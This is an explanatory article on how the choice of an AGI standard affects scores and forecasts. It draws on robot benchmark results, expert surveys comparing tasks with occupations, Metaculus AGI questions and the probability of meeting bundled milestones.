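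Other standards involve physical ability, though not always explicitly. A robot needs hands to make coffee or cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, which includes nursing and construction. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, note that some researchers make a body part of the definition of AGI. On their five-level scale for robots, a level 1 robot does a single task, a level 2 robot combines skills from a fixed set, and a level 3 robot handles very different types of task but is unreliable at new ones. A level 4 robot handles open-ended tasks, and a level 5 robot also has humanlike social understanding and full independence. They placed the robots of early 2025 between levels 1 and 2.

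The weight given to physical ability can greatly change a system's score. Suppose a system has full marks for every cognitive ability and 12 out of 100 for physical ability. It scores 100 if the standard leaves out physical ability, 92 if physical ability is one of eleven equally weighted domains, and 56 if physical ability gets half the weight. Someone who wants AGI to mean a replacement for human labor could defend a weight of half. That weight would be strange in a standard of intelligence, because a paralyzed person can lose nearly all ability to move without becoming less intelligent.

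### What robots could do in 2026

The 12 in that example is a real success rate, not a score on an AGI test. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Since people do such tasks routinely, this is good evidence that robots lacked the breadth of an ordinary adult at home. But the finding predates the robots that Figure tried in 30 rented homes in September.

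Google DeepMind's July results for Gemini Robotics 2 show how uneven a robot's skills can be. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the humanoid robot Apollo succeeded 76.3% of the time at picking things up from a shelf and 45.7% of the time from the floor. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a trash bag and 32% at a task with a dustpan. If those two results are independent, it would complete both chores in a row about 14% of the time. These tasks are varied enough to show some breadth, but most of the success rates are too low for a useful household robot. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also describes the model as far from tidying a room as easily as a person does.

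Perception is more advanced. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a related model identifies key moments in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. This skill is important for making coffee, but a robot must also handle the cup without spilling it.

With robots, an evaluator must again decide what counts as part of the system. Google says no single robot suits every task, and it designed Gemini Robotics 2 so that different machines can share information and hand work to one another. A wheeled robot might work indoors while a humanoid crosses rough ground. If the evaluator counts the whole fleet as one system, that system can do a wider range of tasks than any one of its robots.

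A robot may also do poorly because of its hands rather than its AI. Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal tools suggests checking this by having people operate the same robot by remote control. If a practiced operator could screw in the bulb nine times out of ten, the robot's 36% success rate would be mostly due to the AI. If the operator also succeeded only about a third of the time, the robot would need better hands before the test could provide much evidence about its intelligence.

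## How the choice of standard changes forecasts

A forecast of AGI predicts when a system will meet a particular standard, so two people who agree about the future of AI can still name years that are decades apart. AI systems usually score lower on standards that include physical work and are expected to meet them later. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found that a small change in wording can also shift forecasts by decades.

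### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

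Each respondent gave three forecasts, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for occupations (774 respondents).

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet forecasts for the two differ, and the gap appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, put full automation of occupations 122 years away.

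| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they imagined occupations but not when they imagined tasks. Others may have given a date for adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, when they describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment.

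The order of the questions may also affect the forecasts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. This drew their attention to the occupation that is hardest to automate, which determines the date for all occupations. Physical work probably doesn't fully explain the difference in forecasts, because the jobs respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

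The forecasts also changed with the wording of the question, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the year in which a milestone would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a stated year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to roughly 2040 and 2057.

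### Later panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Under the survey's definition, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

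This standard requires parity across occupations but uses a task-range rule within each one. It is easier to meet than the 2023 wording because it leaves out physical work and allows some failures and a higher cost, but harder because it compares the system with very good professionals.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' 2050 is therefore not the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. If one person held all the median views, her chance of AGI by 2050 would be

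$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%$$

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065, so the unconditional probability by that year is $0.80 \times 0.75 = 60\%$. It would reach 50% around 2057.

Other groups expect AGI much sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Dropping physical work from the standard probably explains part of the difference from the 2023 survey, but the two surveys also had different groups of respondents, and the AI Futures Project is known for its short timelines. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for some of the disagreement about AGI, but people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very different dates.

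### The "weakly general" question

The two best-known public forecasts are on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict the answers to questions and revise their predictions later. The older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can do four things.

| Item | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Untestable in the original contest, which has ended; disputed for substitutes |
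| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | Met on the score, but training is hard to check |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

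None of these items requires a minimum in every subject. The SAT item, for example, uses the score for the whole mathematics section, so strong algebra can make up for weak geometry.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every task except the Atari game as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to do them all. A newer model could presumably match all three results, but someone would have to show that it does.

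The Turing test is also less settled than his count implies. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which a judge tries to make the system fail. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute games, but a judge with more time who knew chatbots' usual weaknesses would be much harder to fool.

The SAT item has a different problem. One version of the question restricted training on past SAT exams, and outsiders usually can't check what a company used to train its models.

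Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will learn the Atari game in under 30 minutes. In November 2025 the median forecast was April 2026, but the broader question was still open in October 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished a long game, *Pokémon Red*, in May after about 112,000 steps. But *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, while *Pokémon* players can take as long as they like to choose a move. Companies also have little commercial reason to train a leading model on a 1980s Atari game, so the item could stay open long after a model is capable of it.

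### The "general" question

Barnett (2020) set a harder group of requirements in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A copy with the same title on Manifold, where people bet with play money, preserves an earlier wording of the question in full.

| Item | Rule for the score | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | One well-designed demonstration | No known demonstration |
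| Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, by a robot that follows human-readable instructions | One satisfactory demonstration | No known demonstration |
| A question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covering 57 subjects | A 90% average; earlier, also at least 75% in every subject | Average met |
| Interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS | 90% correct with one answer per problem | Probably achievable, but developers rarely report it now |

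The subject test is the only item that has ever combined an average with a minimum. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that by March 2026 the minimum was gone. Suppose a system scores 92% in 56 subjects and 30% in the other one. Its average is

$$\frac{56 \times 92 + 30}{57} \approx 90.9\%$$

It would pass the newer rule and fail the older one. The older rule measures breadth better but is more vulnerable to errors in the test. If the answer key for one subject were wrong 30% of the time, a system that always knew the right answer would score about 70% in that subject and fail.

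The robot is probably the item that will be achieved last. The humanoid that usually failed to install a light bulb in July would struggle to assemble a model car, which has many small parts. But this question requires only one success, so the robot need not be reliable.

### How the medians have moved

The Decoder reported the medians for 2022 and 2023. The later figures come from Barnett's question page and from Metaculus listings in June and October 2026.

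| When people made the forecast | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast dates moved more than 15 years earlier after the release of the first popular chatbots, then drifted later. Early in 2025, the median for the general question was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By September 4, 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. It then moved more than two years earlier in less than two months. Astra's results are an obvious explanation, but other news could have contributed.

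The median forecasts for the two questions were about three years apart in October 2026, although both came from the same website and many of the same people probably answered both questions. Choosing between the two bundles therefore changed the forecast by about as much as two months of dramatic news.

The ranges are wide as well. In October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the answer to the weakly general question would be earlier than September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. The answer can be a past date because it is the date when a qualifying system first became public, even if judges accept the system later. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions. Others may have thought a qualifying system already existed but no one had proved it.

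### The last item sets the date

Both questions require every item. If $T_i$ is the date of item $i$, the earliest possible date for the bundle is therefore

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

It may be later still, since one system has to do everything. Ignore that complication for a moment and suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the general question's items by the end of 2029: 95% for the subject test, 90% for programming, 70% for the Turing test and 50% for the robot. (The numbers are invented.) If the items are independent, the chance of all four is

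$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 \approx 30\%$$

Each item has at least even odds, but the chance of getting all four is less than one in three.

Independence is unrealistic, because better AI would help with every item. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that the general pace of progress settles everything. In that case, progress fast enough for the robot is also fast enough for the other three items, so all four happen with probability 50%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the items are independent as before. The chance of all four is then

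$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.299 \approx 46\%$$

Each item keeps its original probability, and only the correlation between the items has changed. However strong that correlation is, the chance of meeting all of them can't exceed 50%, which is the chance of meeting the robot item alone.

| Bundle | Independent | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| All four items | 29.9% | 46.0% |
| Without the subject test | 31.5% | 46.3% |
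| Without the robot | 59.9% | 68.0% |

Removing the easiest item hardly changes the chance of AGI, but removing the robot doubles it in the independent case and raises it by 22 percentage points in the correlated case. Two people could therefore agree on the forecast for every item and still disagree about AGI, only because one person's standard includes the robot.

The effect on dates can be larger. Suppose each of four items has even odds of happening within four years, and the chance that it is still undone halves every four years. If the items are independent, the bundle reaches even odds when

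$$\left(1 - 2^{-t/4}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{2}$$

which gives $t \approx 10.6$ years. With the same strong correlation as before, it takes only 5.2 years. A person who imagines each occupation as a separate obstacle will therefore give a much later date than one who expects general progress to overcome them together. This might explain some of the gap in the survey of AI researchers, though nobody seems to have tested it.

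Forecasts in that survey also plainly violate the rule. Respondents gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, 27 years away. Human workers do this task, yet the date for *every* task was 2047.

Metaculus forecasters at least put the standards in a consistent order, expecting the broader one to be met later. In October 2025, the median forecast for a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, while the general bundle was expected in 2033. Only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, compared with about 1,800 for the bundle, so the four-year difference is not an exact measure of how much time the bundle's other items added.

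### Questions that someone can settle

A forecast is hard to score if people can't agree on whether the event has happened. The Metaculus questions avoid much of this problem by specifying tests and pass marks. They also require a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answers or describe its progress while it assembles the model car. This rules out four separate programs behind one interface, but a single network trained specially for the four tests could still qualify, even though it might be useless for anything else.

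A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, stood at 76% that the first system to satisfy that question would not deserve the name AGI. The market's author will resolve it by whether he or she feels comfortable using the term, so traders are mostly predicting one person's opinion.

A forecasting question must also specify how to decide whether its standard has been met. The general question can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The developers' statement is the weakest of these, because developers gain from saying yes. When OpenAI's president made his September claim about AGI, he didn't say that Astra could pass the question's four tests, and the question stayed open.

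Leaving the decision to experts in general doesn't solve the problem. Manifold's question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. A named committee can be biased too, but everyone knows in advance who will decide.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses its own panel's future opinion as a standard, which is easy to measure but can be easily misread. In one question, it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for progress by 2030. A forecaster might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress", which is different from believing that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out this confusion, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

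Tests can also disappear before anyone passes them. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed as "Ambiguous". The Turing test item in the general question is safer because it accepts any sufficiently similar test. A good rule for retired benchmarks would also specify the replacement, or at least who chooses it and how hard it must be. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, so a question that may stay open for decades needs such a rule from the start.

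Forecasting questions also need a rule for changes of wording. When the general question dropped its minimum of 75% per subject, existing forecasts then applied to a slightly easier event. The change probably moved the median very little, since the robot and Turing test requirements are harder to meet. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rightly asks who may revise a threshold, and a forecasting site should publish the answer with the question.

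People can disagree about whether even a narrow milestone has been met. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, they disputed whether AI had matched the best human transcribers and whether it had won at the video game *StarCraft*, where DeepMind's program could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so someone judging a forecast may have to decide whether a laboratory would have succeeded if it had tried.

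### Forecasting one ability at a time

Questions about individual abilities are easier to check, and many close soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Prieto (2023) examined 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. AGI forecasts have no comparable record, because no AGI question of this kind has closed with an accepted date.

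Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasters were right about machine-learning research but too optimistic about programming. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, forecasters expected 88% and the best result was 80.9%. A single forecast of "AGI by 2030" could not have shown this difference.

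More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These errors are a reason to expect the panel's 2050 date to move earlier, but not proof that it is wrong, since progress on software tasks may not carry over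 to every non-physical occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel partly to avoid vague questions about AGI. For example, it asks panelists when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A transport planner can use the answer without settling on a definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, with forecasts that show how the dates depend on policy and investment.

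Separate forecasts can't replace a forecast of the whole bundle, however, because they don't show how likely the items are to succeed or fail together. With chances of 95%, 90%, 70% and 50%, the chance of all four could be anywhere from 5%, if no two failures happened together, to 50%, if the other three items always succeeded whenever the robot item, the least likely, did. Someone who needs to know when one system will do everything should ask forecasters for the probability of that as well as the probability of each item.
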